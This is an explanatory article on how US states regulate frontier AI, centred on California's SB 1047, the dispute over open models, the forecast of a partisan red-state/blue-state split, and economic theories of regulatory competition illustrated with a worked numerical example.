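# AI safety and party politics in the US states: does regulatory divergence harm safety?

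## How US states regulate AI and what the dispute is about

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In American state politics, the term mostly refers to preventing large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so most new law on the subject comes from the states. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill on advanced models. The fight over it gave rise to the claim that AI policy would split by party if California, which Democrats govern, restricted open models (models that anyone can download and alter), with Democratic states writing safety rules and Republican states offering AI companies a home without them. A second claim is that such a split would make AI less safe.

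Republican and Democratic states could regulate AI differently with little effect on safety if the rules of a few large states governed every major developer anyway. Differing state laws could also harm safety even without a party split, for instance by making a company's safety staff spend time on duplicate paperwork.

Versions of both claims appeared soon after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, the policy writer Dean Ball warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause" if the safety movement responded to the defeat by joining unions and anti-disinformation campaigners in a push for much broader rules. Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, thought much of the damage was already done. Advocates had once been able to present safety law as common sense even to pro-business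 parties, but now any politician who proposed such a law could expect organised opposition from the first day. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, came closest to the predicted split when it blamed the urge to regulate on "left-leaning states" and promised companies that left California a welcome in Texas.

These were forecasts and advocacy. The camps Leicht described did not follow party lines. Safety advocates were on one side, and industry, open-source developers and sceptical academics were on the other. Kohler (2024) recounts in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that some of the bill's best-known critics were California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

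Politicisation means that an issue becomes contested between parties, while polarisation means that the parties' positions move apart. An issue can be politicised without becoming very polarised, as when candidates attack one another over it and then vote for similar laws. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state AI bills from 2019 to 2022 and found broad support in both parties. They name four things that can set off party conflict over a new issue: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who lobbies them, and which older field of policy (policing, say, or labour law) the bill ends up in. Their survey drew 129 replies from 7,355 legislators and closed in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so it serves only as a baseline for the later argument.

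A party is most clearly responsible for a state's laws when it holds a trifecta, meaning the governorship and both legislative chambers. After the elections of November 2026, Democrats will probably hold 22 trifectas and Republicans 17, with ten states divided, according to NHPR's *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures* (2026). Nebraska is not counted because its legislature has a single chamber. Republicans held slightly more trifectas than Democrats before the vote, and nearly all the state AI laws in this dispute date from that period. "Red state" and "blue state" are less precise terms, since some writers use them to describe control of government and others the presidential vote. The two can differ, as in Texas, the standard example of a red state, which loses its Republican trifecta when Democrats take over the state House.

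### Frontier models and open models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Legislators have to define these models by something a company can measure, usually the amount of computation used to train them, because a developer can know that figure before the model exists. The common threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, which Illinois uses in a July 2026 law. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Today that probably means a handful of companies.

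The amount of computation used to train an AI model is a rough measure of how dangerous it is. Leicht observes that even firm supporters of compute thresholds often concede this but say nobody has a better measure. The thresholds' coverage will also change over time, because more companies will cross them as computing gets cheaper, while better training methods may let a highly capable model stay below them.

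An open model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests. After release, the developer can still watch for misuse, close an account, correct a fault or switch the model off.

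Publishing the weights removes most of those means. The developer cannot recall copies already on other people's computers, and a legal order to stop distribution does not affect those copies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, supported SB 1047 partly for this reason. According to Kohler, he argued that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm, and that prohibiting illegal activity in the terms of service does not remedy it.

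Legislatures also have to decide who should be responsible when somebody modifies a model and does harm with it. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, costs far less than training a model from scratch, and users can remove the developer's safeguards this way. Under SB 1047, liability stayed with the original developer if less than $10 million was spent on fine-tuning, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). The rule protected small developers who build on other people's models, but it left the company that published the weights exposed to liability for what strangers did with them.

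That exposure is one reason critics feared that such laws would discourage open release. Another was the duty to be able to shut a model down, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) says provoked debate about open-source development. Late amendments limited the duty to models under the developer's control. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* argued that open release also has safety benefits, because access to weights keeps power from concentrating in a few laboratories and lets more people work on making the models safe. People who all say they want safer AI therefore disagree about restricting open models, and neither position belongs naturally to one party.

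### How a state can bind a company based elsewhere

A state can regulate anyone who does business there, within constitutional limits on how far one state may burden trade with the others. California can therefore set conditions on a Texas-based developer that sells subscriptions to people in San Francisco. A Californian developer that moves its offices to Austin remains subject to Californian laws of this type unless it gives up its customers in California.

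That threat is stronger when the state's market is larger, and California is the largest state by population and by economy. By July 2026, three states had frontier-safety laws: California, New York and Illinois. They hold about 20 per cent of the US population, but lawmakers put their share of the national AI market at about 40 per cent, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Those lawmakers have an interest in a high estimate, but even if the share were half that, few developers with national ambitions could afford to stay out of the three states.

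California also matters because most of the leading developers work there. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state. Leicht points out that an authority anywhere that wanted to halt a training run or inspect a model still in development would often have to have it done in California. This power over enforcement weakens when companies move away, unlike the state's power over the market. The prediction of red-state havens is therefore stronger for rules that require on-site inspections than for rules about what a company must publish or report.

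### Preemption and the patchwork

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, but whether a president or a federal agency can do so alone is in dispute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says they cannot, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A milder form, floor preemption, sets a national minimum that overrides weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in place.

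Supporters of a single national rule call the present situation a patchwork, meaning that one national business faces many differing state laws. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* uses the word on behalf of startups. As an example, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies, said at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that some online safety laws require a company to verify its users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it needs to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports Schruers' view that the costs fall hardest on small businesses, some of which may leave the stricter states. That argument is weaker for frontier laws, whose main duties exempt small companies. Center for Data Innovation's *California's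 AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025) argues instead that SB 53, California's 2025 frontier law, has some merit in its content but is harmful as a state law because it fragments the market and makes a bipartisan national law harder to reach.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, took the other side on the same panel and called the states "laboratories of democracy". The argument is that states can try different rules and Congress can copy whatever works. Fiefia's bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, much like the laws of the three Democratic states. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so the dispute is partly about what the states should do until Congress acts.

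### What counts as an AI law

Tallies of state AI laws put very different things under one name. Six kinds matter for the dispute:

- Frontier-safety laws cover the developers of the most capable models and aim to prevent catastrophes. The developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have such laws.
- Algorithmic-discrimination laws cover software that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Colorado passed the first broad one in 2024 and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law built around notice to the people affected.
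- Chatbot and child-safety laws typically require a company to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and to guard against sexual content for minors and encouragement of self-harm.
- Deepfake laws deal with synthetic images, sound or video that imitate real people, above all sexual images made without consent. Laws on labelling are close relatives. Connecticut, Washington and Utah now require developers to embed data that lets a viewer check whether AI made or altered a picture or video, as Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* reports.
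- Data-centre laws concern the buildings that house the computers, and they regulate electricity prices, water and tax breaks. Oklahoma's 2026 law makes large users pay the costs that they impose on the electricity grid.
- Government-use laws bind public agencies. Much of the earliest state legislation was of this kind, Jacobson and colleagues note. Texas's 2025 AI law puts more of its burden on agencies than on private companies, according to *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation*.

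Only the frontier laws concern AI safety in the narrow sense. A limit on a data centre's water supply, for example, does not affect whether a model can help somebody build a weapon. The distinction is a little blurred, though, because in September 2026 California began to require companies to assess risks before launching new chatbots, a method that comes from frontier safety.

The number of state AI laws depends on what is counted. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 in 2025 and another 109 in the first half of 2026. It lists data-centre laws separately, with 37 and 28 for the same periods. The computer industry association CCIA counted 131 laws enacted in 2025 out of 1,134 bills introduced, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*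 (2026). CCIA's count may be lower partly because it dates from November. Engine found that only two legislatures sent frontier-safety bills to their governors in 2025. Both bills became law, equivalent to about one in eighty of the AI laws in the university's count for that year.

The partisan split also depends on which laws are counted. By July 2026, 61 per cent of states with Republican trifectas and 69 per cent of those with Democratic ones had enacted some AI law that year, a small difference. Chatbot laws were slightly more common in Republican states, with eight Republican-trifecta states and six Democratic ones passing them. All three states with frontier-safety laws have Democratic trifectas, which is a complete split but one based on only three cases.

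### Chronology

DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024) gives the date of the first of these events, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers the elections.

- 7 February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
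- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first state law on frontier models.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on frontier models.
- 6 July 2026: Illinois becomes the third state with a frontier-safety law.
- 23 July 2026: Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduce the FRONTIER Act.
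- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress and six new state trifectas.
- 19 November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan outlines a FRONTIER Act with floor preemption.

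## California's 2024 bill and the prediction of a split between red and blue states

SB 1047, which never took effect, would have required developers of very expensive AI models to plan for catastrophes, test for them and take reasonable care to prevent them. The prediction of a partisan split starts from the accusation that the bill restricted open models, so its exact wording matters.

### What the bill required

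The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing threshold but not the dollar figure. No model qualified in mid-2024. The most advanced had used about a tenth of the necessary computation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2024) analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

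The bill covered only extreme harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill also covered crimes on the same scale by a model acting with little human supervision, and other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harms where the model had only provided information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

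A developer's duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. The protocol also had to cover what other people might later do to the model, including removing its safeguards. The developer had to publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

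Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable one of the listed harms. The developer had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2026 it would also have needed an outside audit every year. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and could not punish employees who took their concerns to the state. Companies running large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to cut that customer off.

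The attorney general was mainly responsible for enforcement. A developer could be fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for a later one. For a model at the threshold, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to stop.

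Critics objected to the liability provisions in particular. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* replied that ordinary negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, and that the bill made this duty clearer for AI developers. The bill listed factors for courts to consider, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. An earlier version had set a stricter standard, requiring "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

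The bill's definition of a developer had no geographical limit. Ball pointed out in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that Wiener meant the bill to reach any company doing business in California. Ball called this a "Sacramento Effect", comparing it to how the European Union sets rules that technology companies then follow worldwide. He meant it as a complaint, but that reach would also have made the bill hard to avoid by moving to a red state.

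### Why critics called it a restriction on open models

SB 1047 had no rule specifically against open models, but critics complained that a company that published its model's weights might be unable to meet some of the bill's duties, while a company running its own service could meet them.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the training method behind today's language models, set out the technical case in June 2024. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) distinguishes releasing a model, which means handing over its weights and code, from deploying it, which means running a system that uses them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so Howard wanted the law to cover deployment but not release. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly deploy models and seldom release them, so a rule on release would mainly affect competitors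 that release their models openly. Howard later added that he had learned from the privacy committee that the original definitions were always meant to cover systems, and that a drafting error had obscured this.

The bill's supporters answered that a rule on deployment could not stop the people they were worried about. Scott Alexander (2024), in *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, imagined Meta publishing a model that al-Qaeda then adapts for terrorism. Al-Qaeda would be the deployer, and it is unlikely to comply with Californian regulations. The company that published the weights is the last party in the chain that obeys the law. This reply is strong for the harms that SB 1047 covered, but it would be much weaker for harms like discrimination in hiring, where the deployer is usually a business that regulators can find.

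Howard's other objection was that a developer can hardly promise what other people's modified versions of its model will do, because a little fine-tuning can reverse a model's behaviour. He gave the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese open model whose answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang followed the government's line. Outsiders fine-tuned it for roughly 0.03 per cent of its original training time, and the new version described mass internment in Xinjiang.

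The privacy committee supported the bill but shared this doubt. The version it reviewed made the original developer responsible for modified copies until someone had used nearly a third as much computation on them as the original model had taken. The committee was not sure that anyone could meet that responsibility. It cited leaked figures, which it thought were roughly right, that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI reported that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour at around 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount.

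The sponsors responded with a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which the final text combined with a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who spent less on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener presented the figure as a response to the open-source community. But no figure could have suited both publishers and small firms, because a higher threshold would have left publishers responsible for more modifications, while a lower one would have brought small firms under the law.

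The bill was also imprecisely drafted. Read literally, the final definition of a modified copy covered a small fine-tuning job only if it cost more than $10 million, which would exclude most of the cases people were arguing about. Both sides still read the bill as holding the original developer responsible for cheap modifications, and the duty to plan for later changes had no lower limit.

Another critical piece, *Block SB 1047*, warned that developers could be liable for ordinary uses that turn criminal in combination with something else, such as when a model writes an email and a criminal adds a link to malware. The final text addressed this fairly well by excluding harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model had materially contributed to that software's ability to do the harm.

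The most widely heard complaint concerned the shutdown duty, or "kill switch". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that it would devastate open-source AI, and Pelosi cited her. In June the privacy committee had assured open-source developers that the duty covered only models a developer itself controlled. But the bill's wording at that stage applied the limit "controlled by a developer" only to modified copies, not to the covered model itself. The final text applied it to both. Alexander calls Li's claim false, and he is right about the final text.

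Supporters argued that amendments like this had largely settled the open-source question, according to the Carnegie Endowment. They also argued that the bill mostly put into law what developers had already promised the White House in 2023 and an international summit in Seoul in 2024. But the shutdown amendment did not change the rest of the bill. A publisher still had to take reasonable care that its model, and other people's versions of it, would not enable a catastrophe, even if it did not control those versions. For this reason, Ball thought the bill would gradually put an end to open models at the frontier. Accountable AI criticized opponents of the bill who ignored its $100 million threshold, but it also considered the chill on open frontier models the more serious concern.

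The burden would have depended on how dangerous the model was. If testing found nothing alarming, a developer could have recorded the tests, published its protocol and released the weights. If testing showed that the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, a court would probably have ruled that safeguards any user could remove were not reasonable care, and publication would have been unlawful. Supporters wanted that outcome. The hard cases were models whose tests gave no clear answer, where fear of a lawsuit might well have discouraged release.

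### The prediction as an argument

In 2019, five years before the bill, some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, discussed whether to back Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate who took AI risk seriously. Opponents feared that backing him would lead people to see AI safety as a partisan issue. Others thought this fear excessive. They argued that many important policies have come from one party pushing hard for them, and that an idea both parties find agreeable is also easier for both to ignore.

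Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) gave the general warning an academic form before anyone had introduced SB 1047. They were mainly concerned with the rivalry between people who work on AI's present harms and people who work on its future dangers, and they pointed to climate change and the Covid pandemic as cases where division had damaged policy. The fight in California added the element of geography. Set out in full, the prediction runs like this:

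1. A Democratic state passes a safety law that burdens the release of open models.
2. Opponents present other states, mostly Republican ones, as the free alternative.
3. National party leaders take up the two positions.
4. Voters and politicians come to regard AI safety as a Democratic cause.
5. Safety policy stalls wherever Republicans can block it, and reverses when they win power.

The steps of this prediction came from different sources. In August 2024, Ball made the clearest early case that the bill would burden open release. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's invitation to companies leaving California, published in The Cannon Online's *The California Approach*, is the clearest statement of the second step. For the third, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* pointed to the 2024 Republican platform, which called for AI development "rooted in Free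 Speech and Human Flourishing".

After the veto, Ball warned that safety could become a generic left-wing cause. His warning is the best-known version of the fourth step, but his reasoning was different. He was responding to Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had asked whether people worried about extinction should now join a broad coalition behind one omnibus bill. On that account, AI safety becomes a left-wing cause because of the allies its advocates choose, even if no Republican state does anything. Ball suggested instead breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency or whistleblower protection, and looking for agreement on each. California did something close to this in 2025 with SB 53.

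The fourth step therefore does not depend on the second and third. AI safety could become a Democratic cause even if states didn't compete for AI companies, and states could compete without either party rejecting safety. Showing that Texas wants data centres, for instance, does little to show whether Republicans oppose testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The climate comparison and advice on staying non-partisan

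People who fear the last two steps usually have climate policy in mind. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that climate campaigners had a universal message, since everybody's children need a habitable planet, and gives three reasons why the issue became partisan anyway. First, the remedies threatened particular industries, which spent decades and a great deal of money persuading people that climate was a left-wing hobby. Second, the remedies resembled things the left already favoured, such as regulation and international coordination. Third, activists took positions on many unrelated causes, which confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicion that climate policy came packaged with those causes.

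The essay therefore recommends that safety organisations endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI, and take no positions on subjects other than AI. It also recommends that people with public roles in AI safety keep their views on issues such as housing or the Middle East to themselves, and that the movement seek champions in both parties, because a universal message will not produce them on its own.

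The advice is sensible, but the history in the essay supports it only modestly. Two of the essay's three reasons have nothing to do with how activists behaved. The oil industry would have fought a carbon tax no matter how disciplined the campaigners were, and the tax would have looked like regulation regardless of who proposed it. The essay also gives no evidence of how much the unrelated causes contributed.

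Some differences between AI and climate make a partisan split more likely, and others make it less likely. Rules for AI companies resemble policies the left already favors, as the essay notes, while competition with China appeals to the right. AI companies have not taken a common position, at least on SB 1047. The protection of the ozone layer is a more hopeful precedent than climate, because the evidence of harm was clear and manufacturers helped work out a remedy. The worst AI scenarios do not yet have such clear evidence behind them.

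One reader of the essay objected that the left was the movement's natural ally, and that aversion to the left had led many safety-minded people to work for AI companies instead of opposing them. The writer replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam, which makes it an unlikely ally for people who fear that AI will be too capable, and listed Republicans who have voiced concern, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis. Another reader doubted that environmentalism is simply left-wing, since nearly half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour action on climate. This reader expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right.

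Some people in the safety movement advise leaving open models out of bills altogether. They expect the main danger to come from large laboratories and governments, and think that hostility to open models has given opponents a cause to organise around. Others reply that an organised opposition would have formed against any serious regulation. A simpler rule is to insist on sponsors from both parties. SB 1047's four legislative sponsors were all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

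All this advice assumes that advocates' choices make a difference. Some people think they make very little. In their view, the American two-party system and primary elections that reward sharp positions eventually make every prominent issue partisan, and the same will happen to AI once enough voters care about it. They want to pass safety laws early and quietly, while the parties are focused on other issues.

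Leicht's *Seductive Salience* (2026) reaches similar advice by a somewhat different argument. He writes that once an aspect of AI becomes prominent, policy on it depends more on the economy and the public mood and less on its merits. Politicians attach AI to whatever they were already fighting about. Bernie Sanders, for example, fitted AI safety into his long campaign against corporate power and made proposals that Leicht considers unsound. Leicht thinks frontier safety needs precise rules, so advocates and companies should settle it by compromise before it becomes a campaign issue. He concedes that this postpones the public's say and is uneasy about it. He does not think a retreat into party lines is inevitable.

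### How the prediction fared in 2024

The alliances over SB 1047 did not follow party lines neatly. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it. So did Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump for president that summer, though GZERO Media (2024) reports that he said only that California should "probably" pass the bill. Alexander notes that Musk's support still helped the bill's backers because nobody could dismiss him as an enthusiast for Democratic regulation.

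The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as nine California Democrats in Congress. Among these Democrats were Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who all represented the San Francisco Bay Area. Ball remarks that senior federal politicians rarely comment on state bills. Among AI companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Musk's company xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favour it after amendments. Alexander reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, with strong support among both Republicans and Democrats.

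This counts heavily against the third step, at least for 2024. The Republican platform had loosely taken a side, though its phrase about free speech and human flourishing is compatible with many safety laws. Democratic leaders did not take the other side, and Pelosi was the most famous opponent of a Democratic bill. Reason itself described a change of mood in both parties and noted that the Federal Trade Commission, then under a Democratic chair, had publicly supported open-source AI.

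Resistance to the bill grew over the summer. The Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. In late August the final version passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. We cannot tell from these totals how far members divided by party. Party conflict is also hard to observe in California, because Democrats hold such large majorities that most real disputes happen among themselves. For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence against the view that prominent issues always become partisan. SB 1047 was prominent, with more than 120 Hollywood figures signing a letter in its favour, but neither national party needed to take a position on it.

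Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove equally dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed. He promised to work on new rules with outside experts, including Fei-Fei Li. An override needs two-thirds of each house, and the bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of that.

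Alexander did not believe the explanation. Opponents had spent months demanding guarantees that the bill would not affect small developers, and he could find nobody who opposed it for covering too few of them. He blamed lobbying by technology investors close to Newsom, though his account relies on anonymous sources who supported the bill. He also mentions a more generous reading, that Newsom wanted to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Howard took the same position, and it has the same weakness when the user is a terrorist.

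On either reading, a Democratic governor stopped a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed. Pressure from donors and employers within the governing party was enough to stall safety policy, though no Republican had the power to block it. The fifth step does not allow for this possibility.

The fear of losing business to other places played a part, as the second step suggests. GZERO reports that in May, before the bill reached him, Newsom warned against overregulating AI and said he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries". He may not have been thinking of Republican states, and he did not mention open models. But he was thinking about competition well before he decided on the bill, and that may have mattered more than anything Texas actually offered.

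There were early signs of the fourth step, safety's move to the left. Alexander had assumed that socialists would never accept people like him as allies, so he was surprised when two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, treated the bill sympathetically. He thought the safety movement had earned some credit with socialists by standing up to large technology companies. SAG-AFTRA's support was another sign, although Ball suspected that many of its actors just disliked AI. Still, safety was not a Democratic cause in 2024, when many senior Democrats opposed the bill.

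SB 1047 provides no evidence of what happens after a change of power, because it never became law and Democrats have governed California throughout. The nearest evidence is federal. Jacobson and colleagues see AI policy becoming more partisan after early cooperation. One of their examples is the federal AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration kept but renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

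## When states compete for business: theory and results from other fields

When Newsom worried in 2024 about ceding AI to other states, he assumed that strict states lose companies to lenient ones. Economists and lawyers have argued over that assumption since the 1950s. Some think competition between governments gives people the rules they want, while others think it weakens every state's rules. In a few fields, the strictest state's rules have spread to the rest. Most of the evidence concerns pollution, guns, cars and public health, some of which resemble AI much more than others.

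### Theories of regulatory competition

Regulatory competition means that states set their rules to attract or keep businesses. The hopeful view of it goes back to Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), which assumed that towns offer different mixtures of taxes and public services and that people move to the town whose mixture suits them. People "vote with their feet", as Stoddard puts it in *Charles M. Tiebout, A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures, 1956*, and end up among neighbours who want much the same as they do. On this view, differences between states are a good sign, because people can choose between, for example, a state with lax pollution rules and plenty of factory jobs and a neighbouring state with cleaner air and fewer jobs.

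The theory assumes that people can move freely and know what each town offers, and that one town's policies don't affect people in the next. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, worked out a rigorous version and found that it holds only under very special conditions, which make public goods behave almost like private ones. When he relaxed those conditions, some of his examples had no stable outcome and others had a wasteful one. Frontier AI breaks the assumption that one place's policies don't affect its neighbours, because moving to a state with a stricter AI law would not protect anyone from an engineered pandemic.

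The pessimistic view grew out of company law. In 1933 Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice, complained that states were competing to offer companies the loosest charters. William Cary renewed the complaint in 1974, with Delaware as his main example, and argued for national standards, according to the encyclopedia article *Race to the bottom*. Environmental lawyers took up the idea. In their version, one state relaxes its pollution rules to attract factories and its rivals do the same, which leaves no state with an advantage and all of them with dirtier air than they would otherwise have chosen. Regulatory competition with this result is called a race to the bottom.

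Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, disputed this reasoning in 1992. A state that relaxes a pollution rule gains jobs, but its residents breathe dirtier air. If its government weighs both, it will relax the rule only when the jobs are worth the dirtier air, and competition between states does no more harm than competition between shops. Revesz added that federal pollution standards would not end the rivalry, because a state that can't offer a factory laxer air rules can offer it lower taxes or weaker rules on something else.

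Four legal scholars soon published replies. One of them, Peter Swire, gave several reasons for federal rules, including economies of scale, since a single national agency can build expertise that fifty state agencies would have to duplicate. Swire thought this argument had weakened by the 1990s because many states had developed large and sophisticated environmental agencies. The argument is stronger for frontier AI because few state governments have anyone who can judge whether a developer has tested its model properly.

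Revesz's defence of competition between states applies to harm that stays within one state. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) accepts that harm crossing state lines is a sound reason for federal action, though he thinks people overestimate how common it is. Such harm, which economists call an externality, can occur without a race to the bottom. A state might have strict air-quality standards and still encourage power plants to build tall chimneys near its downwind border, so that the smoke falls on another state. Large-scale harm from AI mostly crosses state lines, so Revesz's arguably successful defence of competition has less bearing on it than his concession about cross-border harm.

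Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's car-emission standards, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect" for the European Union. In Bradford's account, the effect requires a large market, a regulator able and willing to enforce strict rules, and rules that apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for each market. When Ball complained that SB 1047 would have a "Sacramento Effect", he was predicting that AI would meet these conditions.

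The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia defended state AI laws by calling states laboratories, an image that goes back to Brandeis in 1932. The best example from environmental policy is emissions trading, in which polluters buy and sell permits. State and local governments tried several such systems under the Clean Air Act and found faults in their design. In *Environmental Federalism*, Oates doubts that Congress would have created its successful 1990 programme against acid rain without that experience.

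Policy experiments in one state help others only if those states learn from the results. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Is democracy declining in the American states?*, the political scientist Jacob Grumbach presented evidence that when states copy policies that have succeeded at elections, they copy only from states run by the same party. If that holds for AI, California may learn very little from a good law in Utah. Frontier safety laws are also hard to evaluate. A few years of experience can show what a safety plan costs and whether companies file honest ones, but not whether the plan prevented a catastrophe that was unlikely in any single year.

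### A worked example

The effect of a strict rule depends heavily on what makes a company subject to it. Suppose that over a given period a developer earns 100 from customers across the country, including 14 from California, where it has its offices. Over the same period, moving the offices would cost 5, and complying with a new California safety rule would cost *c*.

Suppose the rule applies to companies located in California. A developer that stays keeps 100 − *c*, and one that moves keeps 95, so a developer leaves if *c* is more than 5.

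Now suppose the rule binds everyone who sells to Californians. Moving saves nothing, because the developer still has to pay *c* and ends up with 95 − *c*. It can avoid the rule only by no longer selling in California, which leaves it with 86. It will do that only if *c* is more than 14.

| Cost of complying | Rule binds companies located in California | Rule binds everyone selling in California |
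|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stays and complies, keeps 96 | Complies, keeps 96 |
| 8 | Moves, keeps 95 | Complies, keeps 92 |
| 16 | Moves, keeps 95 | Gives up California, keeps 86 |

Other states can strengthen a rule on sales by adopting the same one. If New York and Illinois accept the paperwork that the developer has already prepared for California, the developer pays *c* once and can avoid it only by leaving all three markets. Those markets account for 20 of its 100, so it would stay until *c* reached 20. If the three states require different paperwork, *c* rises too, and much of the advantage disappears.

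Next, suppose a lenient state attracts the developer away from a rule based on location and gains jobs worth 5. Free of the rule, the developer builds a model with an expected national harm of 20 (the size of the possible disaster multiplied by its probability). The lenient state's residents bear 2 of the 20, so the state is 3 better off. The country is 15 worse off if the jobs are new, and 20 worse off if they only moved from California.

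A state that bore the whole 20 itself would turn the developer away, as Revesz expects, but here 18 of it falls on other people. If ten such states were each lenient to attract a different developer, every state would gain 5 and bear 2 from each of the ten models, leaving it 15 worse off than if all had refused. Yet each would still do 3 better by being lenient, whatever the others did. No state can solve this alone, but an agreement between the states or a federal law could.

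None of this happens under a rule on sales unless *c* is very high. The developer still wants its Californian customers, so it complies, and the lenient state can attract it only with ordinary advantages such as cheap land and low taxes.

The example assumes that the rule works, so that compliance removes the expected harm of 20. It ignores what the developer saves by escaping the rule, and the chance that staff may refuse to move. It also assumes that everyone knows *c*, but the developer knows it best and has reason to exaggerate it, so a legislature may weaken a bill in response to a threat that the company would never carry out. The figure of 20 is invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real one.

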